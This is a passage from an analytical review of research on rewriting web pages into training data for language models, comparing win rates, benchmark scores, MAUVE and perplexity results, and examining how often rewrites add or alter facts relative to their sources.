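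The rewrite's recording date is faithful to the web text but may not be accurate. The web text describes a live recording on November 22. According to the Chicago Symphony Orchestra's *125 Moments*, a series on its own history, Solti and the players recorded the Bruckner early on November 21 and performed it in concert the following evening. The engineers may have recorded on both days, or one of the dates may be wrong. The rewriter copied the date, which was the best it could do with only the web text.

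The distilled response is much worse. It dates the first tour of Russia and Eastern Europe to 1971, with concerts in Moscow, Leningrad, Warsaw and Prague. In this version, the orchestra made a Grammy-winning recording of Tchaikovsky's Sixth Symphony in Moscow and recorded Shostakovich's Fifth in Leningrad.

The 1971 tour was real, but the nine countries listed in the Chicago Symphony Orchestra's *The CSO’s 1971 Tour to Europe*, from Finland to Italy, were all outside the Soviet bloc. It was the orchestra's first tour of Europe, Solti was one of its two conductors, and the players made a recording of Mahler's Eighth in Vienna that won three Grammys. The model may have retained some of these facts and generated the rest around them. A later entry in the orchestra's *125 Moments* describes a visit in 2012 as its second trip to Russia, which rules out one in 1971. The distilled response also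 calls the tour one of the first by a Western orchestra to the region since the Second World War, although the Boston Symphony had played in Moscow in 1956, according to Time's *Orchestras Pursuing the U.S. Ideal*.

Llama-2-70B-chat wrote both responses, so the difference in accuracy came from the page. When given the page's text, the model conveyed about twenty specific facts with one slight distortion. Without it, the model gave the wrong year, cities and recordings in an equally confident tone.

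### Thin sources and high scores

The sources contain anywhere from 5 to about 35 claims, but the rewrites are similar in size, with 16 claims for Shazam and 20 each for San Jose and Chicago. The rewriter may have learned roughly how much a good answer contains, which would lead it to cut a long article and expand a single sentence. Three quarters of the claims in the Shazam rewrite are additions, compared with a quarter for San Jose. The San Jose additions supply reasons, because the article gives many facts but few explanations. Whether a source contains enough material therefore depends on the question.

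This is weak evidence, because Shazam is also the only example that requests a piece of writing rather than information. A press release needs several paragraphs and a quotation or two, whatever the source contains. To separate the two explanations, one could give the rewriter the same 30 words with a plain factual question, or Apple's full release with the same request, and see which change reduces invention more.

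The grader scored the raw web text, so a high score doesn't mean that the rewriter added little. The pair with a 5 has the most additions, and the pair with a 1 has none. Chicago's low score probably reflects its clutter, which a rewriter can remove without adding facts. Missing content is harder to repair, because the rewriter has to recall it from memory or make it up. Missing content should also lower the score on this scale, so a single sentence probably shouldn't have received a 5 as a press release, and the grader may have made a mistake.

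One example for each score is too few to tell whether the rewriter generally invents more for high-scoring pairs. The Shazam text, a single sentence from Apple, is unusually short. The web texts that passed the filter were on average more than ten times as long, so most of them would have given the rewriter much more to copy.

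## How much better are models trained on rewritten responses?

Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on web text before and after rewriting. Rewriting raised the win rate by 2.7 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter model and by 4.3 points for the 70-billion one, though much of this gain disappeared on a later version of the test. Llama-2 came out in 2023 and today's models far surpass it, so the scores themselves are outdated. The comparison is still useful because the base model, the source of the text, the number of pairs and the test all stayed the same.

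### Win rates with and without rewriting

As with the earlier win rates, GPT-4 compared each model's responses with those of text-davinci-003 on the 805 prompts of the AlpacaEval test. Nguyen and colleagues mixed the seed pairs into every dataset.

| Training data | Llama-2-7B, 12,800 pairs | Llama-2-70B, 51,200 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma text, filtered | 71.70% | 87.42% |
| Dolma text, rewritten without filtering | 73.44% | 90.52% |
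| Dolma text, filtered and rewritten | 74.38% | 91.74% |
| ClueWeb text, filtered | 70.77% | 88.18% (41,800 pairs) |
| Open Orca (answers by GPT-4) | 74.20% | 87.31% |
| ShareGPT (answers by ChatGPT) | 72.69% | 88.56% |

With only 805 prompts, some of these differences could be luck. A win rate p measured on n prompts has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). If the two models' results are independent, the standard error of the difference between them is the square root of the sum of the squared errors:

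7B: √(1.59² + 1.54²) = 2.21 points, for a gain of 2.68

70B: √(1.17² + 0.97²) = 1.52 points, for a gain of 4.32

The gain is therefore about 1.2 standard errors for the small model and 2.8 for the large one. If rewriting made no difference, chance would produce a gap of at least 1.2 standard errors nearly 25% of the time, and a gap of at least 2.8 about 0.5% of the time.

These figures are rough. Both models answered the same prompts, so comparing them prompt by prompt would probably be more precise. But the calculation leaves out differences between training runs on the same data. Nguyen and colleagues report a single win rate for each dataset. Repeating all the runs would have been expensive, since one run of the 70-billion-parameter model took 64 GPUs for 16 hours.

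The 7-billion-parameter results are also less reliable because Nguyen and colleagues trained each model for 600, 900 and 1,200 steps and reported the highest of the three win rates. They did this for every dataset, so it doesn't obviously favour rewriting, but it inflates the scores and makes a difference that was already within the noise depend more on chance. The 70-billion-parameter models all trained for a fixed 1,600 steps on the full datasets, which is another reason to give that result more weight.

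The large model lost to text-davinci-003 on 12.6% of prompts when trained on filtered web text and on 8.3% when trained on the rewritten version, so rewriting reduced its defeats by about a third. It reduced the small model's defeats by about a tenth.

Rewriting can also be compared with collecting more data. When Nguyen and colleagues quadrupled the filtered Dolma text for the small model, from 3,200 to 12,800 pairs, the win rate rose by 3.8 points, not much more than the 2.7 points from rewriting. The large model had a higher win rate with 25,600 rewritten pairs (90.22%) than with twice as many pairs that had not been rewritten. A developer short of good pages might therefore do better to rewrite the ones at hand than to search for more.

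Rewriting without filtering also beat filtering without rewriting, by 1.7 points for the small model and 3.1 for the large one. Only the second difference, at about two standard errors, is much evidence that rewriting helps more than filtering. Once the text had been rewritten, filtering added 0.9 and 1.2 points to the win rate, and neither figure is clearly above zero. This is a small gain for a step that discards more than 86% of the pairs. But the filter might still help factual accuracy by removing pages that don't answer their question.

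At 7 billion parameters, models trained on the rewritten pairs scored about the same as those trained on Open Orca. At 70 billion, they scored about two standard errors higher than those trained on ShareGPT, the best of the other datasets.

### A stronger opponent

By 2024, text-davinci-003 was too easy to beat, so AlpacaEval 2.0 replaced it as the baseline with the much stronger GPT-4 Turbo, which is also the default judge. Nguyen and colleagues ran this version on their 70-billion-parameter models, once with GPT-4 Turbo as judge and once with Claude 3 Opus.

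The new version also corrects for length, because model judges tend to favour long answers. It uses a logistic regression to estimate how much the length difference between two answers affects the judge's choice, and then to predict the win rate for answers of equal length.

| Training data (51,200 pairs) | GPT-4 Turbo, corrected | GPT-4 Turbo, uncorrected | Claude 3 Opus, corrected | Claude 3 Opus, uncorrected |
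|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 16.71% | 11.90% | 17.66% | 9.63% |
| Rewritten without filtering | 17.44% | 12.66% | 21.54% | 15.34% |
| Filtered and rewritten | 16.68% | 12.07% | 19.09% | 12.86% |

With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, rewriting the filtered text made almost no difference before correcting for length and none after. With Claude 3 Opus as judge, rewriting gained 3.2 points before the correction and 1.4 after it. Claude rated the unfiltered text highest.

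Nguyen and colleagues gave these results less prominence because the scores were too close together to separate the datasets. The scores were that close, but the test should have been able to detect an improvement as large as the original one. In the first test, rewriting raised the large model's odds of winning from 6.9 to 1 to 11.1 to 1, a factor of 1.6. If a better model's odds are higher by the same factor against every opponent, as in chess ratings, the uncorrected GPT-4 Turbo score, which rose from 11.9% to 12.1%, would have risen to nearly 18%, a gain of more than three standard errors.

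Nguyen and colleagues also warn that GPT-4 may favour models trained on GPT output. This could distort the comparison with Open Orca or ShareGPT, but it can't explain the lack of a gain from rewriting, because neither the raw web text nor Llama-2's rewrites came from a GPT model.

A more likely explanation is that rewriting mostly improved things that text-davinci-003 did badly. Its answers were often brief and plain, so a tidy, complete, on-topic answer had a good chance of beating them. GPT-4 Turbo's answers were already tidy and complete, so a model had to beat them on something else. This is a guess, and Claude's verdicts fit it less well because they do show some gain against GPT-4 Turbo.

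### What a model judge rewards

The judge in AlpacaEval reads a prompt and two answers and picks one. It can easily see whether an answer is direct, clear, well organised and expert in tone. The rewriter was instructed to produce nearly the same qualities, so a higher win rate mainly confirms that the trained model has picked up that style. This is a benefit, because chat model users also want clear and direct answers. But the rewriting prompt's only instruction about facts is to avoid adding new ones, which the judge cannot check.

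A model could learn many false details without affecting its win rate. The training pairs come from tens of thousands of web pages on all sorts of subjects, and the 805 test prompts cover hardly any of those subjects. If a model learned from the San Jose rewrite that the light rail mainly serves the downtown area, the error could lower its win rate only if a prompt was about public transport there and the judge detected the mistake. The judge doesn't have the original article, and the false statement is as fluent as the true ones around it.

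Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured how much a judge misses when it can't see the source. One of their tests used LLM-AggreFact, a set of claims labeled by whether a source text supports them. They scored three judges by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it leaves alone. Guessing gives 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Their prices differed by a factor of ten or more, but even the best judge without the source did far worse than the worst judge with it.

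In one of their examples, a user asks what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. An assistant retrieves three passages and replies that they don't contain enough information to tell. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs, since it sounds like a sensible refusal to guess. When the judge also received the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range per square foot.

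The second answer in AlpacaEval probably doesn't help the judge check the first. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge a correct summary of a news article instead of the article itself, its balanced accuracy was 0.552, no better than when it had neither. In AlpacaEval, the second answer may also be wrong, because it comes from another model.

Relying on such a judge can also make a system worse. In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its answers using feedback from a judge that wasn't given the instructions the answers were supposed to follow. The share of requirements the answers met fell from 84% to 70%. When they told the model to revise without feedback, the share rose to 87%. A developer who adjusts a rewriting prompt until the win rate goes up is in a loosely similar position, because the judge's preferences guide the changes and the judge has no record of what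 the rewriter did to the page.

Better instructions to the judge solve only part of this. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), a paper on the failures of model judges, includes a prompt that asks for separate verdicts on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. Separate verdicts would show whether rewriting had improved only the style, but the judge would still have to assess correctness from memory.

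### Tests with an answer key

Scores on multiple-choice tests do not depend on a judge's preferences. Nguyen and colleagues ran four: HellaSwag (choosing the next sentence in a scene), ARC (school science), PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and MMLU (knowledge of 57 academic and professional subjects).

| Test | 7B, filtered | 7B, filtered and rewritten | 70B, filtered | 70B, filtered and rewritten |
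|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 60.6 | 56.8 | 68.1 | 66.8 |
| ARC | 59.1 | 56.7 | 69.4 | 69.1 |
| PIQA | 76.1 | 74.5 | 81.8 | 81.4 |
| MMLU | 35.6 | 36.6 | 62.8 | 61.4 |

Rewriting lowered seven of the eight scores. Most of the drops are small, but the 3.8-point drop on HellaSwag is too large to be chance if Nguyen and colleagues used the test's standard set of about 10,000 questions.

The drop on HellaSwag looks like a side effect of the change in style, and one that any kind of assistant data would produce, rather than a loss of knowledge. At 7 billion parameters, models trained on the two datasets of raw web text scored 60.3 and 60.6, while those trained on answers written or rewritten by a model all scored between 54.2 and 57.3. The 70-billion-parameter models show the same split. HellaSwag takes its scenes from video descriptions and how-to pages, and the right answer is the sentence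 that actually came next. A model fine-tuned on ordinary web prose is probably better at picking that sentence than one fine-tuned on assistant-style answers.

MMLU comes closer to testing what a model knows, and there rewriting gained 1.0 point at 7 billion parameters and lost 1.4 at 70 billion. Even this test is a poor measure of knowledge after fine-tuning. The small models' scores ranged from 33.8 to 45.7 depending on the dataset, and 12,800 examples can hardly teach a model twelve points' worth of facts in 57 subjects. The top score went to Open Orca, which consists of converted academic language tasks, so its advantage may be partly practice with that kind of question. None of the four tests asks about the facts on the web pages, so they can't show whether the model learned those facts correctly. (Tests designed to measure truthfulness are a separate matter.)

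### Mathematics and science, where the rewriter adds the reasoning

Yue and colleagues compared original and rewritten answers on a much larger scale. They fine-tuned models on 1 to 10 million of their question-answer pairs, either as extracted from web pages or after refinement, and tested them on two sets of mathematical problems and on ARC. They also varied whether the model learned to predict the whole text or only the answer. Accuracy rose consistently with more data and when refined pairs were combined with training on the answers alone. They show this in curves without exact figures and don't summarize the effect of refinement separately, so it's hard to tell how much it contributed by itself.

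Training on the full refined dataset raised Mistral-7B's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 11.2% to 36.7%, and its average over seven tests by 14 points. These impressive headline gains are relative to the model before any fine-tuning, so they include the effect of the questions and the original answers as well as the refinement.

Fan, Wang and Liu (2025), in *MegaScience*, isolated the refinement step and found a large effect. They extracted about 650,000 question-answer pairs from university textbooks and had DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, complete the answers using the source text. Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on the result, averaged 58.33% over 14 tests, compared with 13.15% without the refinement.

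A score of 13.15% is suspiciously low. On the six tests in chemistry, computer science, medicine and physics, which are largely multiple choice, the model trained on unrefined pairs averaged 20.37%. Random guessing would score slightly higher, since one of the six tests offers only two options. A model that had merely learned less science would score near chance or above it. This one had probably learned to give bare or badly formatted answers that the scoring program couldn't read, or to skip the reasoning it needed to reach a correct answer. Refinement clearly matters here, but the 45-point gap is weak evidence of how much more the model knows.

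Scores on these tests are in one respect better evidence than a win rate, because a model can't reach the right answer through style alone. But the improvement seems to come largely from what the rewriting added. Fan and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 because many textbook answers left out intermediate steps, and Yue and colleagues had the same problem with web pages. A rule against adding anything would have excluded much of what made the data useful.

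Outside mathematics, such additions may not follow from the question. Yue and colleagues give an example in which someone asks for the two main ways of classifying minerals, and the web answer lists luster, streak, breakage and hardness. The refined answer divides the criteria into physical and chemical properties and adds crystal form, density, chemical composition and reactions with other substances. Yue and colleagues present this as a success, and it is a better answer. But most of its material comes from outside the page, so it would score lower on a test of faithfulness because of the same changes that they praise.

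### A larger gap with newer models

Jiang and colleagues come closest to repeating the original comparison with a newer trained model, Llama-3-8B. They applied several methods to the same collection of web pages, using Llama-3-70B-Instruct to generate 100,000 pairs with each method. They trained the model on each dataset five times and averaged the scores.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench (out of 10) | IFEval |
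|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.18% | 0.31% | 1.78 | 16.26% |
| Backtranslation, raw web text as the answer | 5.24% | 2.81% | 3.74 | 26.85% |
| DoG-Instruct, answer mostly extracted from the page | 11.75% | 8.07% | 5.92 | 36.60% |
| WebR | 25.33% | 16.50% | 6.95 | 41.40% |

In the first three tests, a model judges the answers. IFEval uses instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words, and the table gives the share of prompts on which the tested model followed all of them. WebR's lead of almost 15 points on IFEval therefore can't be due to the judge's preferences.

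Rewriting can't explain the whole gap between WebR and raw web text. Two thirds of WebR's examples are editing tasks, which are good practice for IFEval, and the other third start from the model's own answers. The gap therefore also reflects new kinds of tasks and some distillation.

DoG-Instruct, the extraction method of Chen and colleagues, achieved about two thirds of WebR's improvement over raw text on IFEval and about a third on AlpacaEval 2.0. So a good part of the benefit seems to come from removing clutter and choosing a question that fits, which is less likely to add false claims than free rewriting.

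The gap is still far larger than the few points that Nguyen and colleagues found, probably because the two teams treated the raw text differently. Nguyen and colleagues kept only the best-graded pairs, mixed in thousands of human-written answers and marked the web text with its own tag, so their model could learn how an assistant writes from the human-written answers. Jiang and colleagues list backtranslation as requiring no human effort, so their version presumably had no such examples, and a model that learns how to answer only from raw web pages has much more to gain from a rewriter.

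Jiang and colleagues also varied the mixture of the two kinds of examples, using GPT-4o-mini as the generating model. The variant closest to what Nguyen and colleagues did contains only pairs in which the page serves as material for the answer and the trained model never sees it. The model trained on this variant scored almost as well as the one trained on the normal mixture on AlpacaEval 2.0 (33.41% against 34.17%) and IFEval (42.54% against 43.55%). On MMLU, it scored 52.68%, below both the model trained on the normal mixture (61.15%) and Llama-3-8B before any fine-tuning (60.56%).

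Jiang and colleagues credit these pairs with improving "knowledge acquisition", which is hard to reconcile with an eight-point loss on the only broad knowledge test in the comparison. As with Llama-2, part of the loss may come from less practice with exact answer formats, since the model no longer saw any editing tasks. The win rate and IFEval score barely changed, so anyone looking only at those would have missed the loss.

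### Rewriting for pretraining

The most recent comparisons concern pretraining, where the model learns from far more text and doesn't need to sound like an assistant. Simply asking a model to rewrite web pages seems to help much less there. *RePro* (2025) reports that models of about 400 million parameters did little better overall when trained on pages rewritten by Qwen3-4B, a small model, than on the original pages. Fine-tuning the rewriter on examples by the much stronger GPT-4o didn't change this. The rewritten text became clearly more useful only after the rewriter was trained with reinforcement learning to produce better pretraining data, with rewards that included faithfulness to the original page.

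Patel and colleagues had better results with less rewriting. They pretrained models from scratch on either web documents or question-answer pairs made from the same documents, using the same number of training tokens. The pairs made from each document could not be longer in total than the document, which left room for about three pairs on average. The models trained on pairs gave better free-form answers than models trained on the original documents or on text that other researchers had rephrased.

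Some of this advantage is expected, because a model trained only on questions and answers should be good at answering questions. At least 80% of each answer is copied text, so rewording can't account for much of the improvement. It must come mainly from adding a question and picking out the passage that answers it, and neither step requires the rewriting model to restate the facts in its own words.

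## Does the content come from the page or from the rewriter?

A rewriter can edit a web page and keep its facts, or it can take only the subject from the page and write the answer from what it learned in training. In the second case, the result is close to a distilled response, and the developer could have left out the page.

The three printed examples differ in how much of their content came from the page. Nearly everything in the Chicago rewrite did, but three quarters of the claims in the Shazam rewrite did not. To find the overall balance, Nguyen and colleagues compared thousands of responses at once.

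### Comparing whole collections of text

One study compared sets of 10,000 responses to the same backtranslated instructions: the original web texts, the rewrites, and responses distilled from Llama-2-70B-chat, the model that also did the rewriting. It compared the sets using MAUVE, a metric designed to measure how far machine-written text differs from human text.

To calculate it, a language model (GPT-2 by default) turns each text into a list of numbers, and a program sorts these lists into groups of similar texts. Let P be the distribution of one collection over the groups and Q that of the other. For every λ between 0 and 1, the program mixes the two and measures how far each lies from the mixture:

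R = λP + (1 − λ)Q

x = exp(−c · KL(Q‖R)), y = exp(−c · KL(P‖R))

KL(P‖R) = Σ_i P_i log(P_i / R_i) is a standard measure of how badly R describes P, and c is a constant, usually 5. As λ changes, the points (x, y) trace a curve, and MAUVE is the area under it. MAUVE is 1 when two collections are spread over the groups in the same way and almost 0 when they share no groups.

| Comparison | MAUVE |
|---|---|
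| Distilled responses and other distilled responses | 0.960 |
| Distilled responses and rewritten responses | 0.340 |
| Distilled responses and web text | 0.034 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that rewriting is clearly different from distillation, and that the rewrites lie between the web text and the distilled responses. The page did make a difference, since the rewrites would have scored near 0.96 without its influence. But we can't tell from the scores whether that difference was in the facts.

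GPT-2's representation of a text reflects its style and layout as well as its subject. Suppose the program sorted texts into only two groups, numbered lists and prose, and that all the distilled responses were lists but only half the rewrites were. MAUVE would then be about 0.28, lower than the real figure, even if the two collections contained the same facts. This is an extreme case, but the distilled answer about San Jose is a numbered list and the rewritten one is prose.

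Because of the exponentials, a MAUVE score of 0.34 doesn't mean that a third of the content came from the model's memory. MAUVE also compares whole collections rather than each rewrite with its own page, so shuffling the 10,000 rewrites among the pages wouldn't change the score.

Nguyen and colleagues report how far the rewrites are from distilled responses, but not how close they are to the web text.

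### Length, topics and word sequences

The web texts averaged 499 tokens, the rewrites 468 and the distilled responses 567. If the rewriter had ignored the pages, its answers would probably have been about as long as the distilled ones, but they were 99 tokens shorter. However, the rewriting prompt also included an instruction to leave out extraneous information, which may explain the difference because the distilled responses were generated without it.

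Nguyen and colleagues also counted topics using InsTag, a Llama-2-7B model fine-tuned to label a text with its subjects and intentions. The web texts averaged 8.3 different tags and the rewrites 6.6, about a fifth fewer. Some of the drop must come from removing clutter, since a page that opens with a tag archive and a concert announcement has more topics than a good answer needs. The rewrites still had more tags than the responses in datasets distilled from GPT models, which averaged between 4.4 and 5.2.

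This measure is not very precise. The instructions in the rewritten and unrewritten pairs averaged 5.1 and 5.6 tags, even though they came from the same backward model and passed the same filter. A difference of half a tag between two datasets may therefore mean little, but the drop from 8.3 to 6.6 is much larger.

One measure of diversity is the number of different three-word sequences in a dataset. The web text had the most, the rewrites slightly fewer, and responses distilled from GPT models far fewer. Specific facts produce rare sequences ("in Leningrad on"), so this suggests much of the pages' detail survived the rewriting. But part of the gap between the rewrites and the distilled responses comes from length. With the same number of responses, a dataset averaging 468 tokens per response contains more different sequences than Alpaca-GPT4, which averages 163. The count also doesn't measure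 accuracy, because a wrong date adds as much to it as the right one.

The overlap score from DoG-Instruct would have been a more direct measure, because a rewriter answering mostly from memory would produce text that shares few words with the source page.

### Training on rewritten and distilled responses

Nguyen and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-70B on either the rewritten or the distilled responses to 25,600 of the filtered instructions.

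| Test | Rewritten | Distilled |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 90.22% | 87.58% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo as judge, uncorrected | 13.05% | 11.95% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo as judge, corrected for length | 17.90% | 17.80% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, Claude 3 Opus as judge, uncorrected | 11.86% | 10.50% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, Claude 3 Opus as judge, corrected for length | 17.55% | 17.50% |
| ARC | 69.7 | 70.9 |
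| MMLU | 62.7 | 60.8 |

On the original test, the rewritten responses won by 2.6 points, or about 1.7 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 9% of the time. Against the stronger opponent, the lead is 1.1 points with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, and 0.1 after correcting for length. With Claude as judge, the length-corrected gap is 0.05 points. The MMLU score is higher with rewriting, but the model trained on twice as many rewritten pairs scored only 61.4, so differences of a point or more seem to arise easily.

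Nguyen and colleagues suggest that rewriting did better because it brought in varied information from the web. That may be right, but the prompts also differed. The rewriter received a prompt asking for an expert, engaging, insightful and direct answer, while the distilling model received only the question. Some of the 2.6 points could come from those requests. Ruling this out would require making the same requests of the distilling model.

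Win rates are also a poor measure of what the pages contributed, because they barely reflect false details like those in the distilled answer about the Chicago Symphony Orchestra. The near-tie after length correction is therefore evidence that the pages did little for general chat quality, but not that they did little for the accuracy of the training data, which the Chicago example suggests they can improve a lot.

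The value of a source probably also depends on whether the model could have answered without it. In *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, Ren, Wu and Liu (2024) fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on different versions of the answers to 1,000 questions from each of several reasoning datasets. These included solutions written by people, the same solutions expanded by GPT-4 into detailed steps (a kind of rewriting), and answers GPT-4 wrote without seeing the human solutions.

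| Training answers | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Competition algebra (MATH) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 43.4% | 20.6% |
| Human, expanded by GPT-4 | 50.6% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4 alone | 59.7% | 30.2% |

Here distillation clearly beat rewriting, the reverse of what Nguyen and colleagues found. GPT-4 could solve most of these problems by itself, so the human solution added little and may have made its explanations less natural. But a model can't work out the date of an orchestra's recording by reasoning, so it must either know the date already or get it from a source. If this explanation is right, web pages should become less useful for common subjects as models learn more, but stay useful for obscure or recent ones.

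### Does the rewriter have to be strong?

If the content comes from the page, a modest rewriter should be good enough, but if it comes from the rewriter, a more knowledgeable model should produce better training data.

In small tests by Nguyen and colleagues (2024), with 3,200 and 6,400 training pairs, Llama-2-70B-chat worked better as the rewriter than either Llama-2-7B-chat or the forward model. They took this as a sign that a rewriter needs both alignment and knowledge.

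The experiment supports the claim about alignment better than the claim about knowledge. The forward model has the same size and pretraining as Llama-2-70B-chat, so it presumably knows about as much, and its worse results must come from its much lighter chat training. The 7-billion-parameter chat model knows less, but it is also worse at following a long prompt with about ten requirements, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two weaknesses.

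Newer work on pretraining data suggests the opposite. *RePro* compared a specially trained rewriter of about 1 billion parameters with ReWire, which prompts the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3 to reason about a page and then rewrite it. Models with 1.4 billion parameters averaged 0.297 over 22 tests when pretrained on the small rewriter's text and 0.290 when pretrained on ReWire's, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

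ReWire did better on the world-knowledge tests, with 0.312 against 0.298. *RePro* attributes this to the large model adding facts of its own, which would be distillation during rewriting. It gives the same explanation for another method, in which a 30-billion-parameter model writes question-answer pairs about a page with no reward for staying faithful to it. That method also did well on world knowledge but less well overall.

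A larger rewriter could plausibly add more of its own knowledge, but the effect of size seems small. In an experiment with 400-million-parameter models, ReWire's world knowledge score was 0.212 with a 70-billion-parameter rewriter and 0.209 with a 4-billion-parameter one. The larger rewriter also had the benefit of a separate set of pages, so part of that difference may come from the pages rather than the rewriter's knowledge.

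Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, varied the rewriter's size more systematically. They rewrote web pages with five sizes of Gemma 3, Google's open model, and pretrained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on an equal mixture of rewritten and original text. The table gives the average score over 12 tests for two of their prompts. "Maths problem" turns a page into a word problem with a solution, and "guided rewrite" is the ReWire prompt. The model trained on the best ordinary web corpus scored 13.77.

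| Size of rewriter | Maths problem | Guided rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| 270 million | 13.80 | 13.29 |
| 1 billion | 15.31 | 13.73 |
| 4 billion | 15.06 | 14.58 |
| 12 billion | 14.68 | 14.33 |
| 27 billion | 14.76 | 14.24 |

With the maths prompt, using a rewriter larger than 1 billion parameters didn't help. The result was similar when the pretrained model had 6.2 billion parameters: using a 12-billion rewriter instead of a 1-billion one raised the score by only 0.21 points. That difference means little, because scores typically vary by 0.2 to 0.5 points between repeated runs.

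The guided rewrite is the exception, and it matters here because it closely resembles the prompt used for fine-tuning data. It presents the page as an AI assistant's draft and asks the rewriter to act as an expert and write an improved response, taking details from the draft. With this prompt, a 1-billion-parameter rewriter did no better than ordinary web text, and the 4-billion one gained almost a point. Niklaus and colleagues think this is because the prompt has several steps and is harder to follow. That seems more likely than a difference in knowledge, since the 12- and 27-billion models did no better than the 4-billion one.

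A different prompt asked the rewriter to continue the page, which requires new material. Going from 1 to 12 billion parameters raised the score by about a point with good source pages but not with poor ones. For summaries, which should need no outside knowledge, the larger model did worse with both kinds of page. These results give some evidence that a large rewriter's knowledge helps when it has to supply content, but the evidence isn't consistent.

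These results don't contradict the 2024 experiment, because the two kinds of rewriting have different aims. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) rephrases web pages into polished prose with the stated aim of raising the density and quality of the information already in them. Each rewritten page is a small part of a huge collection, often mixed with original text, and the model learns how to answer users later. In fine-tuning, each response is an example of how to answer, and there are only thousands of them, so a clumsy one does more harm. The rewriter also has to answer a particular question, even when the page doesn't quite answer it. Cost matters less too, because there are far fewer texts to rewrite.

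A good model with 7 billion parameters would now probably follow the rewriting prompt much better than Llama-2-7B-chat did, but nobody seems to have repeated the fine-tuning comparison with current rewriters.

A small rewriter may not preserve facts even if models pretrained on its output score well. The best data in Niklaus and colleagues' comparison came from SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. When they asked it for maths problems, 23% of its outputs contained no digits, and only 57.3% of its equations were correct. Given an article about the architect Paul Revere Williams, its "problem" was to identify him. Qwen 3 got 78.9% of its equations right, but models trained on its text scored lower.

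### Is model-written text simply easier to learn from?

Rewriting might also help for a reason that has little to do with what either the page or the rewriter knows. A language model may learn more easily from text that resembles what it would have written itself. The usual measure of this is perplexity. For a response y of n tokens to an instruction x, it is

PPL(y | x) = exp(−(1/n) Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}))

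A perplexity of 2 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Ren and colleagues found that a model's perplexity was much lower on answers written by language models, even other models, than on human answers to the same questions.

Their cleanest experiment kept the content fixed. They had GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 answer each question and then paraphrase the answer, and sorted the versions into low-perplexity and high-perplexity sets. Across two trained models and three datasets, the low-perplexity set gave better results in all twelve comparisons, although one was practically a tie. For Mistral on competition algebra, accuracy was 30.3% with the low-perplexity set and 23.1% with the high-perplexity set. If the paraphrasing introduced no errors, the wording alone caused this seven-point difference.

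The effect also appears when no stronger model is involved. Ren and colleagues had Mistral rewrite the human solutions in its own style, then trained it on the result. Accuracy on school mathematics rose from 43.4% to 51.0%, even though they discarded about a quarter of the rewritten solutions because they failed an automatic check of the final answer. In algebra, only 24% passed the check even though Mistral had been given the correct solutions, which is a good reason to prefer a strong rewriter for difficult material, whatever its style.

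Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, did something similar with general instructions. They gave Llama-2-7B-chat instructions with reference answers, asked it to write its own responses using the references as a guide, and fine-tuned the same model on those responses. The table shows the AlpacaEval win rates, which compare with 66.0% before any of this training.

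| Dataset | Original answers | Answers rewritten by the model itself |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly (written by people) | 22.1% | 61.6% |
| LIMA | 41.3% | 59.4% |
| Alpaca | 27.6% | 65.1% |
| OpenHermes (mostly by GPT-4) | 65.3% | 72.9% |

Training on rewritten answers raised scores by up to 40 points over training on the originals, and the rewriter can't have contributed any knowledge that the trained model lacked. But in three of the four cases the model still ended up slightly worse than it started, so rewriting mostly prevented damage. Llama-2-7B-chat could already answer like an assistant, and training on short or unusual answers made it lose that ability. Yang and colleagues found that the model forgot less as they replaced more of the original answers with rewritten ones.

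Nguyen and colleagues trained base models, which have no chat ability to lose, so rewriting can't have helped them by preserving it. Ren and colleagues also used models already trained for chat, and they tested only reasoning and programming. Still, predictability likely makes some difference to a base model. Llama-2 and Llama-2-chat share their pretraining, so the rewrites were probably easier for the trained model to predict than a raw page with navigation text in it, which may well explain some of the gain over raw web text. *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) has since tried to apply the idea, proposing a form of perplexity as a guide to choosing how to generate the responses.

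Ease of learning is a much worse explanation for any advantage over distillation. Llama-2-70B-chat wrote the distilled responses entirely itself, without copying names, dates and phrases from a web page, so they should be even easier to predict than the rewrites. If ease of learning were all that mattered, the model trained on the distilled responses should have scored higher than the one trained on the rewrites, but it scored 2.6 points lower on the original test and roughly the same on the later one.

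Highly predictable text also has a drawback, at least in pretraining. Of 10,000 maths problems that Niklaus and colleagues had Qwen 3 write, 7,619 began with the same ten characters, and there were only 40 different openings. SmolLM2 produced 1,897 different openings. They think this variety is why its text made better training data despite the errors. Untidy web pages are one source of such variety, and a rewriter that imposes the same format on every page would remove it.

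## How often does rewriting add, drop or alter facts?

Nguyen and colleagues report no audit of their rewrites, so the three examples they print are the only evidence of how often Llama-2-70B-chat changed the facts. Other researchers have checked samples of rewritten text against its source and found faults in about 4% to 65% of the rewrites, depending on the rewriter, the source and what they counted as a fault. Only one of these audits, by Yue and colleagues, concerns fine-tuning data.

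### Ways to measure fidelity

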